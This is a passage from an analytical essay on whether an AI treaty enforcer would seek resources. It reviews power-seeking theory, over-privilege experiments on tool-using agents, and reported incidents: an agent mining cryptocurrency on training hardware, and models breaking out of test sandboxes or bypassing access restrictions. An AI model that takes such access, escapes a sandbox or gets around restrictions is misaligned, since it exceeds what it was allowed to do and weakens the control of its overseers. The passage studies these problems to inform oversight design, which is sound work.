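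Most of Bostrom's critics accept that resources are often useful but dispute that an AI would therefore seek them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges an earlier step: arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and he argues that the leading accounts do not support them. This matters less for an enforcer with a measurable task, because we can ask directly whether another camera would make the enforcer more likely to detect a breach.

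An agent can be rewarded for having fewer resources even when its task is measurable. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. An enforcer rewarded for having few unresolved breaches on record might likewise prefer fewer cameras, and the council might mistake this for an effort to save money.

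### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known mathematical work on the thesis. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones.

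They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

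The proofs work by counting how many goals make each choice the best one. For example, suppose an agent must end up in one of three permanent conditions: switched off, running at site A or running at site B. A reward function can give these conditions the values 3, 2 and 1 in six possible orders, and "switched off" has the highest value in only two of them. In the other four, the best choice is to stay on.

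Turner and colleagues proved far more general results of this kind. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values to different states. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures available after the first include a relabeled copy of those available after the second. The first action is then optimal under at least as many reassignments as the second, and it tends to leave the agent with more power. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reassignments, because a permanent "off" state leaves only one future.

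Extra compute seems to fit this pattern. If the enforcer can leave the new chips idle, it can still carry out every plan it could with fewer chips, and some new plans become possible.

However, the theorems cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Real AI systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when future rewards count almost as much as present ones. They also acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them at random.

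Seeking more power is not always optimal either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, so choosing the state with more power is not the best option for most goals in that environment.

Thorstad objects that the counting depends on how we describe the options. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, the simple illustration now has twelve possible final conditions, each equally likely to have the highest value. Ten of the twelve are in Dreamland, so the argument that agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most will go to Dreamland. One could reply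 that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same. Thorstad has sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting on which the prediction about shutdown was based.

He also argues that we learn little about how an agent will behave by imagining its values reassigned, because people and artificial agents act on the values they have. Someone who would help an old woman across the street is not close to robbing her just because robbery would look attractive if the values placed on helping and robbing were swapped.

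These objections weaken the case for expecting an agent with unknown goals to seek resources. They are much less reassuring for the council, because it has chosen its enforcer's goal. If training has instilled that goal, the council need only ask whether more sensors would help the enforcer achieve it, and they usually would.

### From a useful resource to a request for one

It can be irrational to pursue something even if it would be useful to have. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of Gallow's aims but would take more time than the money is worth. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire a larger computer, because doing so would delay the milk. Gallow thinks Bostrom's inference overlooks such drawbacks.

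To test the thesis, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and treats those desires as a random draw. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect Sia to like any possible world more than another, that she is as likely to like a world more than average as less, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others. Gallow proves that, on these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one action to another as the reverse, even if one of them would bring her enormous resources.

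Gallow did find three biases in more complicated decisions. Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many situations, and towards actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. She will take the first prize only if she prefers it to all the later ones. With ten prizes, the chance of that is one in ten. But a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards survival, because Sia leans towards playing Russian roulette if that is the only way to get another choice. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources and concluded that the thesis is mostly false.

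The assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated is easy to question, because an agent that likes a world with 100 detected breaches will probably like one with 101 about as much. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that the probability distribution over Sia's desires was the right thing to object to, but asked critics which distribution they would use instead. For an enforcer, a reasonable choice is to give most of the probability to goals close to its mandate, and extra sensors help with most of those.

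Gallow's point about the drawbacks of seeking resources still applies, but asking for them takes an enforcer little effort. Becoming a billionaire takes years, whereas an enforcer that would benefit from 20 percent more compute only has to fill in the council's annual form. Almost any expected benefit makes the request worthwhile. Reading an electricity company's meter data through a login that already works also takes little effort. Taking impounded chips without permission is riskier, because the council might find out and shut the enforcer down. Means-ends reasoning therefore explains requests and the quiet use of existing access better than it explains theft.

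Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. "Goal Realization" means that certain things would help many agents achieve their goals. "Goal Pursuit" means that many agents would be likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" means that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for AI as an existential threat depends on the last claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and even fewer want to rule the world, because they also care about other people and the law.

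An AI enforcer's budget can grow without the enforcer doing anything catastrophic. An enforcer that would never harm anyone to get a camera can still ask for forty cameras every year. Thorstad does not deny that agents pursue resources in moderation, and says he hopes to be paid every month himself. His main objections therefore do not rule out steady pressure for a larger budget.

One of his arguments might still apply to modest requests. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. An enforcer with that much moral understanding might also realize that the council doesn't want to spend a fortune to detect the last fraction of a percent of violations. But asking for another camera isn't wrong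 the way giving people tumors is, so moral understanding alone gives the enforcer little reason not to ask. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence of what it would do with real access.

Thorstad also describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys and came to value the keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. If an enforcer came to value cameras in this way, its demands for more would come from the AI itself, but not from reasoning about its mandate. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations.

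### Can power predict what an enforcer will ask for?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. The agent in the paper chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Each position it could be in lets it bring about certain lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

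If one position offers every lottery that a second offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the larger position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, any agent that cares at all about the outcome is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it. General-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute come close to having this effect, although Tarsney warns that this involves a good deal of idealization.

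Most real choices involve giving something up, so neither position offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position could let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other could let it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest.

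| Agent's goal | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a single bad outcome (worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Reach a single good outcome (worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent prefers to rule out an outcome and the second prefers to make one more likely, so neither position is more powerful for both agents. An enforcer would face a similar choice if the council offered it cameras at forty large data centers in exchange for its access to the chip register. It might accept if it mainly has to stop the largest training runs, but it might refuse if it counts every breach equally, because only the register covers small clusters. The council would have to know what the enforcer values to predict its answer.

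Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or trying to get it would mean giving up too much. The thesis may predict relatively little in a world where many powerful parties hold each other in check.

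A treaty enforcer that depends on a council for its funds is far from absolute power, whereas Bostrom's singleton could already have it. But each time the council grants it access to more data centers, the enforcer may move closer to the singleton's position, where the thesis predicts the most resource-seeking. A long series of reasonable requests could therefore deserve more scrutiny than any one of them alone.

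Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so on balance it may still lean towards power. A developer that trains an enforcer to avoid unnecessary access has some evidence about the enforcer's attitude to power, although it may be wrong about whether the training worked.

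### How many sensors would be enough?

The debate concerns agents in general, but a simple model shows how much an enforcer's requests depend on the exact form of its goal. The model is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose that the probability of detecting an illegal training run with s sensors is

1 − e^(−s/10)

Ten sensors detect a run 63 percent of the time, and twenty detect it 86 percent of the time. Every further ten sensors remove about 63 percent of the remaining chance of a miss. A 99 percent chance of detection takes about 46 sensors, 99.9 percent takes 69, and 99.99 percent takes 92. Each tenfold cut in the chance of a miss takes another 23 sensors.

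An enforcer told to maximize the probability of detection should keep asking for sensors as long as each one raises that probability and nothing else in its objective counts against adding it. It should ask even for the ninety-third sensor, which raises the probability by only about one in 100,000.

| The enforcer's objective | Sensors requested | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize detection | No limit | Approaches 100% |
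| Reach 99% | 46 | 99% |
| Reach 99.9% | 69 | 99.9% |
| Reach 99.99% | 92 | 99.99% |
| Detection worth 1,000, each sensor costs 1 | 46 | 99% |
| Detection worth 10,000, each sensor costs 1 | 69 | 99.9% |
| Detection worth 1,000, each sensor costs 1 plus a side-effect charge of 4 | 30 | 95% |

An enforcer with a 99 percent target has a saturating goal, one it can fully meet. The economist Herbert Simon called aiming for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one "satisficing." *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that the target is then a range of acceptable outcomes, and that an agent behaves differently once it reaches that range. The paper cites earlier work by Michel and Ortner on learning systems that look for actions whose rewards exceed a satisfaction level, so engineers have already tried to build the idea into software.

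The paper also notes that an organism's attitude to risk can switch depending on whether it has met its goal. An enforcer might likewise be cautious above its target and take chances below it. If the council set a target of 99.99 percent but paid for only 46 sensors, too few to reach it, the enforcer would always have a reason to seek unapproved access. An unreachable target therefore protects against resource demands no better than an instruction to maximize.

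The council could instead count resources as a cost to the enforcer. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) does this for computation by subtracting the cost of planning from the agent's utility, so the agent stops searching when further planning would gain it no more than it costs. In the sensor example, if detection is worth 1,000 and a sensor costs 1, the forty-sixth sensor adds about 1.06 and the forty-seventh about 0.96, so the enforcer stops at 46.

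This matches the number for a 99 percent target only because of the values in the example. If the council decided that detection was worth 10,000, the enforcer would ask for 69 sensors. A council that believes a single missed run could be catastrophic might set the value much higher. Even at 1 million, the enforcer would stop at 115 sensors, because the returns from additional sensors fall quickly. If they fell more slowly, a very high value would produce a much larger request.

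A price restrains the enforcer only if it covers everything the enforcer can use. If cameras cost money but the electricity company's meter data is free, the enforcer will use any meter data that helps even slightly. The council would therefore have to charge for equipment, data and access, including access the enforcer already has.

The council could also penalize side effects. Suppose each camera exposes a company's trade secrets to inspectors, and the council adds a penalty of 4 to the camera's price of 1. The enforcer then stops at 30 cameras, and its chance of detecting a violation falls from 99 to 95 percent. Such a penalty covers only the harms the council thought to include. If it applied to cameras but not to microphones, the enforcer would have a reason to ask for microphones.

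A fixed cap, by contrast, limits what the enforcer receives without changing its reasons to seek more. With a limit of 40 sensors, the enforcer would detect about 98 percent of runs. If its objective were still to maximize detection, it would have reason to argue for a higher limit or to look for substitutes the limit didn't cover.

### When the enforcer cannot be sure it has finished

A common reply is that a limited goal does not guarantee limited demands, because an agent can never be completely certain that it has met its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more from checking that there are ten than from stopping. The AI in Gallow's quart-of-milk example might likewise deliver the milk promptly and then spend years confirming the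 delivery.

An enforcer would have much better reasons for doubt. Nobody would tell it about the runs it missed, some of its sensors might be faulty, and the people it monitors might be trying to deceive it. It would need compute to check its own work, and perhaps a second set of cameras to verify the first.

Suppose the enforcer has its 46 sensors but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a hidden fault has left it short of its target. Each round of checks would find and repair half of such faults. If meeting the target is worth 1,000 and each round uses resources worth 1, the first round is worth 25 and the second 12.5. The fifth is worth about 1.6 and the sixth less than 0.8, so the enforcer stops after five rounds, though it would never stop if the checks used no resources.

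A saturating goal therefore needs a penalty for checking, or a rule about how much confidence is enough. For example, the council could tell the enforcer to stop checking once it is 95 percent confident that it has met the target. A deadline would also help, because an enforcer whose mandate covers only this year's training runs gains nothing by checking next March whether it met this year's target. But neither rule reduces the resources the enforcer requests before it reaches the required confidence or the deadline.

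### What an observer would see

If the demands came from the AI's own reasoning, it would ask for whatever most improved detection. After the council paid for more cameras, the enforcer would ask for compute to process the footage. A company that rents out compute would have no reason to ask for cameras unless they created more work for its chips. The enforcer would also waste little. Omohundro expects such systems to improve their own efficiency quickly, because an improvement uses resources once and its benefits continue.

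A fall in sensor prices would help show what kind of objective the enforcer has. Suppose it has 46 sensors bought at 1 each, and the price drops to 0.5. An enforcer with a 99 percent detection target still needs 46 sensors and can return half the money. One that weighs detection against cost buys 53 sensors, so its spending falls from 46 to 26.5. One that maximizes detection spends the whole 46 on 92 sensors and asks for more money.

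The same pattern would appear if the Director-General were one of Niskanen's zealots and the AI had no preference. To distinguish these cases, the council could run several copies of the AI on the same records, giving each a different objective but keeping the operators and their instructions the same. If the copy with a 99 percent target asked for 46 sensors and the copy that maximizes detection asked for 200, the difference would come from the objective. If both asked for 200, the council should look at the operators or the task. The copies must not be able to tell the trial from a real budget round, since an enforcer that wanted more sensors could benefit from asking for fewer during a test.

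To reduce such demands, the council could give the enforcer a target it can reach, charge it for data and access as well as equipment, and decide in advance how much checking is enough. The council should also disable any login the task doesn't require.

The enforcer might resist a later change to its objective, as Omohundro's chess robot resists learning to value checkers. Gallow also found a bias in many decisions towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The council can avoid relying on either view by settling the target and the prices before the enforcer starts work, when the developer can still retrain it and it has no access to anyone's data center.

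## How do today's AI systems behave when extra access or resources are within reach?

AI agents already choose between tools that give them more or less access. An agent here is a language model that carries out requests by running other software, such as a calendar reader or a database query. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether agents keep to the access a task requires. Security researchers call it over-privilege when an agent uses or requests more.

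The experiments most closely resemble the part of the treaty example where the enforcer's login also opens an electricity company's meter data. They give some idea of whether an AI would read that data without needing to. They give no direct evidence about the yearly request to the council, because none of the agents had a budget to ask for.

An agent might take extra access because it has worked out that the access would help with its task, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Or training may have rewarded it for being thorough, so that it collects more out of habit. The broader tool may also be easier to use, or the instructions may not make clear how much access the user meant to allow. The first two causes lie in the AI, while the last two depend largely on the people who design its tools and write its instructions. Researchers can separate these causes better than a council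 arguing over a budget can, because they can change one thing and run the same task again.

### When a narrow tool fails

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, including coding, healthcare and government. Each scenario offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. If the task was to answer a question about a calendar, for example, a narrow tool would read only the calendar, while a broad one could also open email and files.

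The researchers made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch to another narrow tool or move to a broad one. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for the small open model Qwen3-8B, just under 10 percent for GPT-5.2 and about 3 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All of them had the same tasks and tools, so replacing Qwen3-8B with Claude would remove most of the behavior, which means that part came from the AI under the test of origin.

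The temporary failures made escalation much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. An agent that has seen two narrow tools fail has some reason to doubt the third, so many of these choices could reflect reasoning about how to finish the task. But most models were especially likely to choose tools that used administrator powers or skipped a safety check, which are not obvious fixes for a lost connection. Yang and colleagues think repeated failures may reduce an agent's confidence in the narrow tools, but leave the mechanism for further study.

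Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privilege. The researchers tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privilege rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. The other also became far less harmful, but its over-privilege fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. An AI enforcer could therefore refuse every request to spy on a politician and still open more company records than it needs.

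Training aimed at the problem worked much better. It gave models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalized them for moving too early to broad ones. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, with little change in its scores on general tests. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools also helped, but less so after the tools began to fail. The large effect of training suggests that much of the over-privilege was a habit. It doesn't show that earlier training had rewarded the habit, since the models might never have been taught to take permissions into account.

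### When the broad tool is easier to use

Yang and colleagues removed test scenarios whose wording made the broad tools look better. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, deliberately made broad tools more convenient. They studied agents that work from "skills", which are written guides to a kind of task, its permitted scope and the tools it usually needs. Ten models had to pick the right skill for 600 requests and, for another 1,543, pick tools that stayed within the scope of a skill they already had. The requests concerned email, online shopping and computer files.

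Li and colleagues sorted the skills and tools into five levels of privilege, but the models could not see the levels. Narrow tools usually required more details, such as the exact folder or account, while broad ones could often handle the same request with fewer. The table gives the range of failure rates across the ten models.

| Task and type of request | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
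|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill: clear request | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Choosing a skill: wording suggests a wider scope | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Choosing a skill: verb has several meanings | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Choosing a skill: wording suggests full control | 17.5% | 40.8% |
| Choosing tools: clear request | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| Choosing tools: broad tool takes less effort | 75.0% | 97.8% |
| Choosing tools: request names several targets | 12.2% | 68.0% |
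| Choosing tools: request is near the skill's limit | 71.1% | 96.0% |

All ten models did far worse when a broad tool took less effort. The gap was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which failed on 4.5 percent of clear tool requests and 97.8 percent of those where a broad tool was easier. The two groups contained different requests, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks.

These figures overstate how often the agents took too much power, partly because they include cases in which a model did nothing or gave an unreadable answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall failure rate in choosing tools, 66.6 percent, but such cases accounted for 22.8 points of that, and its over-privilege rate of 43.8 percent was the lowest of the ten models. The tool-choice test also counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privilege, even one no more powerful than the right tool. The skill-choice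 test was stricter because it counted a choice as over-privileged only if its privilege level was higher than necessary. Even on that test, every model failed on more than a third of requests overall.

An agent that picks a broad tool because it requires fewer details is using a kind of means-ends reasoning to save effort. But it doesn't need the extra access to reach its goal, and it might stop choosing the broad tool if the narrow one were equally easy to use. Suppose a treaty enforcer has to fill in five fields to read one data center's power use, but only one field to read a whole region's. It may read the whole region's data every time. The excess access would then stem partly from how engineers designed the tool and partly from the AI treating extra access as having no drawback.

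In the tool-choice test, each model received the full text of its skill, which stated what the skill allowed and what its limits were. Nine of the ten still failed on at least 19 percent of clear requests. Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to check each action against the limits. Better models may not solve the problem. Gemini 3.1-Pro failed less often than the smaller Flash model when a broad tool was convenient, but it failed on 22.5 percent of clear tool requests, five times Flash's rate.

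### When the request is vague

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about instructions. It tested seven models on 720 requests in eight settings that involve private data, such as banking, healthcare and travel. Two trained annotators decided which tools the literal wording of each request called for. For instance, a banking assistant asked to check a balance needs to look up the balance but not the customer's past transactions or card details.

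On average, every model called more tools than necessary. DeepSeek-v3 called 1.18 times as many as the task required, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro called 2.39 times as many. DeepSeek-v3's figure was low partly because it missed more of the required tools than any other model did.

Zhang and colleagues wrote each request in a precise, a moderately clear and a vague version, all requiring the same tools. The models used almost only the tools they needed when the request was precise, but called about 2.7 times as many as they needed when it was vague. Since the model and the task were the same, most of the excess came from the wording, and the person giving the instruction could have prevented it.

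The models still had to interpret the vague requests, and not all of them were equally expansive. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple rule for deciding whether to call a tool. Let c⁻ be the cost of leaving out a tool that turns out to be necessary, and c⁺ the cost of calling one that isn't. The agent should call a tool when the probability that it is needed is greater than

c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

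If leaving out a needed tool call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10 percent chance of being needed. More tools pass that threshold when the request is vague than when it is precise. An enforcer that treats a missed training run as 999 times worse than an unnecessary look at a company's records would open any record with more than a 0.1 percent chance of mattering.

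This rule makes over-privilege look like sensible reasoning by an agent trying not to leave anything out. But a habit learned in training could produce the same pattern if people had rated incomplete answers lower than overly inquisitive ones. Zhang and colleagues present the rule as an interpretation and don't claim that the models calculate this way. They did find that making the models' choices more or less random had no significant effect, so chance did not explain the excess.

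Reviewers judged 340 of the extra calls and found 71 percent unwanted, 17 percent neutral and 12 percent wanted. For vague requests, the unwanted share fell to 64 percent, because an assistant that looks ahead sometimes finds what the user would have asked for next. A treaty council would probably be less forgiving than a bank customer, because the enforcer would be looking at other people's records.

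Exact permission lists worked best. When the researchers told the models exactly which tools a request required, the models called almost no others and still used 95 percent of the necessary ones. But when a list allowed extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. If a council gives its enforcer access to extra records in case they become useful, it should expect the enforcer to read them. An exact list also requires someone to know in advance which records the task needs, and in an investigation it's possible that no one does.

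In a further test, four models had to explain how each tool they planned to use related to the request. This raised their exposure of unnecessary private data by 9 percent, apparently because they treated having a reason as permission. Exposure fell by 36 percent when they had to remove unjustified tool calls without first writing out reasons, and by 43 percent when they had to do both. The test suggests that a council that demands written reasons but rarely refuses anything may get more requests, each with a plausible argument attached. It doesn't show how a skeptical human reviewer would do, because the models were judging their own plans.

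### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In these experiments, the researchers placed the extra access in front of the agent, but ROME, an agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, seems to have found some for itself. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall detected suspicious traffic coming from the team's training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, then found that the times of the alerts matched training episodes in which the agent was running tools and code. The agent had diverted training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer.

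A widely discussed post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, claimed that the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) also connected the case to warnings about "convergent instrumental goals". The team's account gives little support for this interpretation. It calls the behavior "instrumental side effects" of training, without explaining the phrase, and says the mining was neither requested nor required for the task. The agent might still have wrongly believed that it needed money, but showing this would require a record of it planning to spend the proceeds on its task, and the account describes none.

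The agent might have picked up mining as a habit during training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a route to a higher reward, but the team's account doesn't report that it raised the agent's reward. Live Science also suggests that the agent may have learned about mining from its training data. That could explain how it knew how to mine, but not why it did.

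Others doubt that mining was the agent's idea. A reply in *sfv's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agent may have accidentally installed malicious software. The commenter argues that the outside connection would have been nearly useless to an agent already running on Alibaba's servers, but very useful to an attacker who wanted to get in. The alerts coincided with the agent's activity, but that doesn't rule this out, because malicious software installed by the agent would have started running during the same episodes. The demand for hardware would then have come from the attacker.

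A commenter on the "going rogue" post quoted a later statement attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model doing a security audit had to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious case. If that is accurate, the model badly misunderstood its task but was not trying to acquire money or hardware. But the statement is second-hand and describes a single task, while the team reported that the violations recurred over several runs. Another commenter wondered whether ROME was responsible or an older model that was generating its training examples.

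An AI enforcer could cause similar trouble by running its analysis on impounded chips. In the ROME case, the first warning came from a firewall, which shows that monitoring only an agent's output can miss this kind of misuse. The case is weak evidence that an enforcer would take the chips because it reasoned they would help it catch more breaches.

### Models that got around restrictions

Other incidents fit means-ends reasoning better because the access had an obvious use. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its closed environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the model was trying to get the solutions to the test, and described it as "accidentally" exploiting the company (Willison, 2026). The solutions would have helped it score well. A model that had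 learned in training to look for shortcuts might have done the same without any broader interest in access.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

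The people running the tests gave the models false information about where they were. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A correct configuration would have prevented the incidents, and a model that took the evidence seriously probably would have too. By the test of origin, both the operators and the AI were responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and the models' behavior.

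The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and that its actions affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so a configuration error can't explain this behavior. The rate in Anthropic's first search was about one in 23,500, but the tasks and conditions differed, so neither figure predicts how often an enforcer would overstep. The models in both sets of tests also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public models.

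Milder cases became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the actions to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less serious than the earlier intrusions.

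Of these cases, the one involving restricted data most resembles an enforcer that accesses a camera feed its owner has closed. The model treated the restriction as an obstacle to getting information. It may have reasoned about what the task required, or it may have persisted out of habit because training rewarded persistence, which helps models finish more tasks. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same model some tasks where restricted data would help and others where it would be useless. A model that reasons about its task should get around the restriction mainly when the data would help, while one that persists out of habit would do so in both cases.

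Developers can restrict a model's access without first knowing why it oversteps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in closed environments, called sandboxes, during research. When the company then uses the models internally, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. A sandbox that works keeps a model away from outside systems whether the model seeks access out of habit or because of its reasoning about the task. A council could similarly disconnect its enforcer from data it doesn't need.

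Researchers can also look for such behavior in simulations. In a follow-up to its work on AI agents that resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, Anthropic used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to test models in invented workplaces where an agent's failure could do harm. Because the researchers were searching for failures, their findings can show what a model might do under some conditions but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

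### What changes when the job lasts for years

The agents in these experiments completed one short task at a time, and Yang and colleagues allowed at most five turns, whereas an enforcer would work for years. None of the three experiments tested whether an agent given extra access would keep it, come to rely on it or ask for more the following year.

Even rare lapses could leave an enforcer with more and more access it never needed, if nobody withdraws the access afterwards. Suppose an enforcer takes unnecessary access in only 1 percent of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it will have done so at least once is 63 percent after 100 tasks and more than 99 percent after 500.

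Real lapses would probably not be independent. Zhang and colleagues found that different models tended to choose the same unnecessary tools. On average, about 76 percent of the extra tools chosen by either model in a pair were chosen by both. An enforcer might therefore make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind and never make it in others. That would make the problem easier to find in a trial, but it would weaken the council's check of hiring a second AI from another company. If both AIs requested the same records, their agreement would be poor evidence that the task required them.

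The council could reduce over-privilege by giving precise instructions, but it can't make all of them precise. "Read last month's power use at these three sites" leaves little to interpret. "Find any large training run that its owner is trying to hide" describes the enforcer's job much better, but it could justify opening almost any record. The council and the operators would be responsible for the broad wording, though narrower wording might let some evaders escape. How much extra access the enforcer took would still depend on the AI, since models differ in how much they take on identical tasks.

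A longer trial could also test the yearly request. Researchers could run several AIs for a simulated year in a mock treaty body, with sensors that sometimes fail and a form for requesting more resources. They could vary how much the extra resources would help, how precisely the mandate is worded and whether unused access expires. An AI that asked for more only when it would help would be reasoning about its task, but if it asked for just as much when the resources were useless, the council would need to train away the habit.

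## Would the people who run and supply the enforcer ask for more?

An AI enforcer would probably employ far fewer people than a human inspectorate. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that analyzes video with AI, where 20 people now do work that once took 2,000. Automation on that scale would remove most of the staff who might have wanted a bigger agency. But someone would still have to run the enforcer, and much of the money that used to pay inspectors would go to the companies that supply its AI, chips and sensors.

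### What each of them would gain

In the treaty example, the Director-General heads the body that hosts the enforcer. A larger enforcer would give this person influence over more data centers, though not many more subordinates. It would also offer some protection from blame. If a hidden training run led to a disaster, the council would ask why the Director-General hadn't requested more cameras, while having requested cameras that sat idle would cause the Director-General much less trouble.

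The developer's interest in more computing would depend on its contract. Suppose the enforcer's compute costs the developer $8 million a year and the council pays $10 million, leaving a profit of $2 million. If the council pays by usage, 20 percent more computing raises the profit to $2.4 million. If it pays a fixed fee, the same increase cuts the profit to $400,000, and the developer has a reason to run fewer checks than the task requires. The treaty would also restrict the developer's training runs, so the developer might want the enforcer to watch it less closely than its competitors.

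Companies that make sensors gain whenever the enforcer monitors another site. Chip makers could also sell to the enforcer, but a strict limit on large training runs would reduce orders from some of their biggest customers. They would therefore gain most from an enforcer that buys a lot of compute but detects few violations.

### Why suppliers help a bureau to grow

A specific factor is an input to production that is worth much less in any other use. The owners of specific factors are the suppliers who gain in Niskanen's model when a growing bureau bids up their prices. In the inspection example, which applies Niskanen's figures to site inspections, their surplus is (d/2)Q², where Q is the number of inspections and d is 0.25, so doubling the number of inspections would quadruple their surplus.

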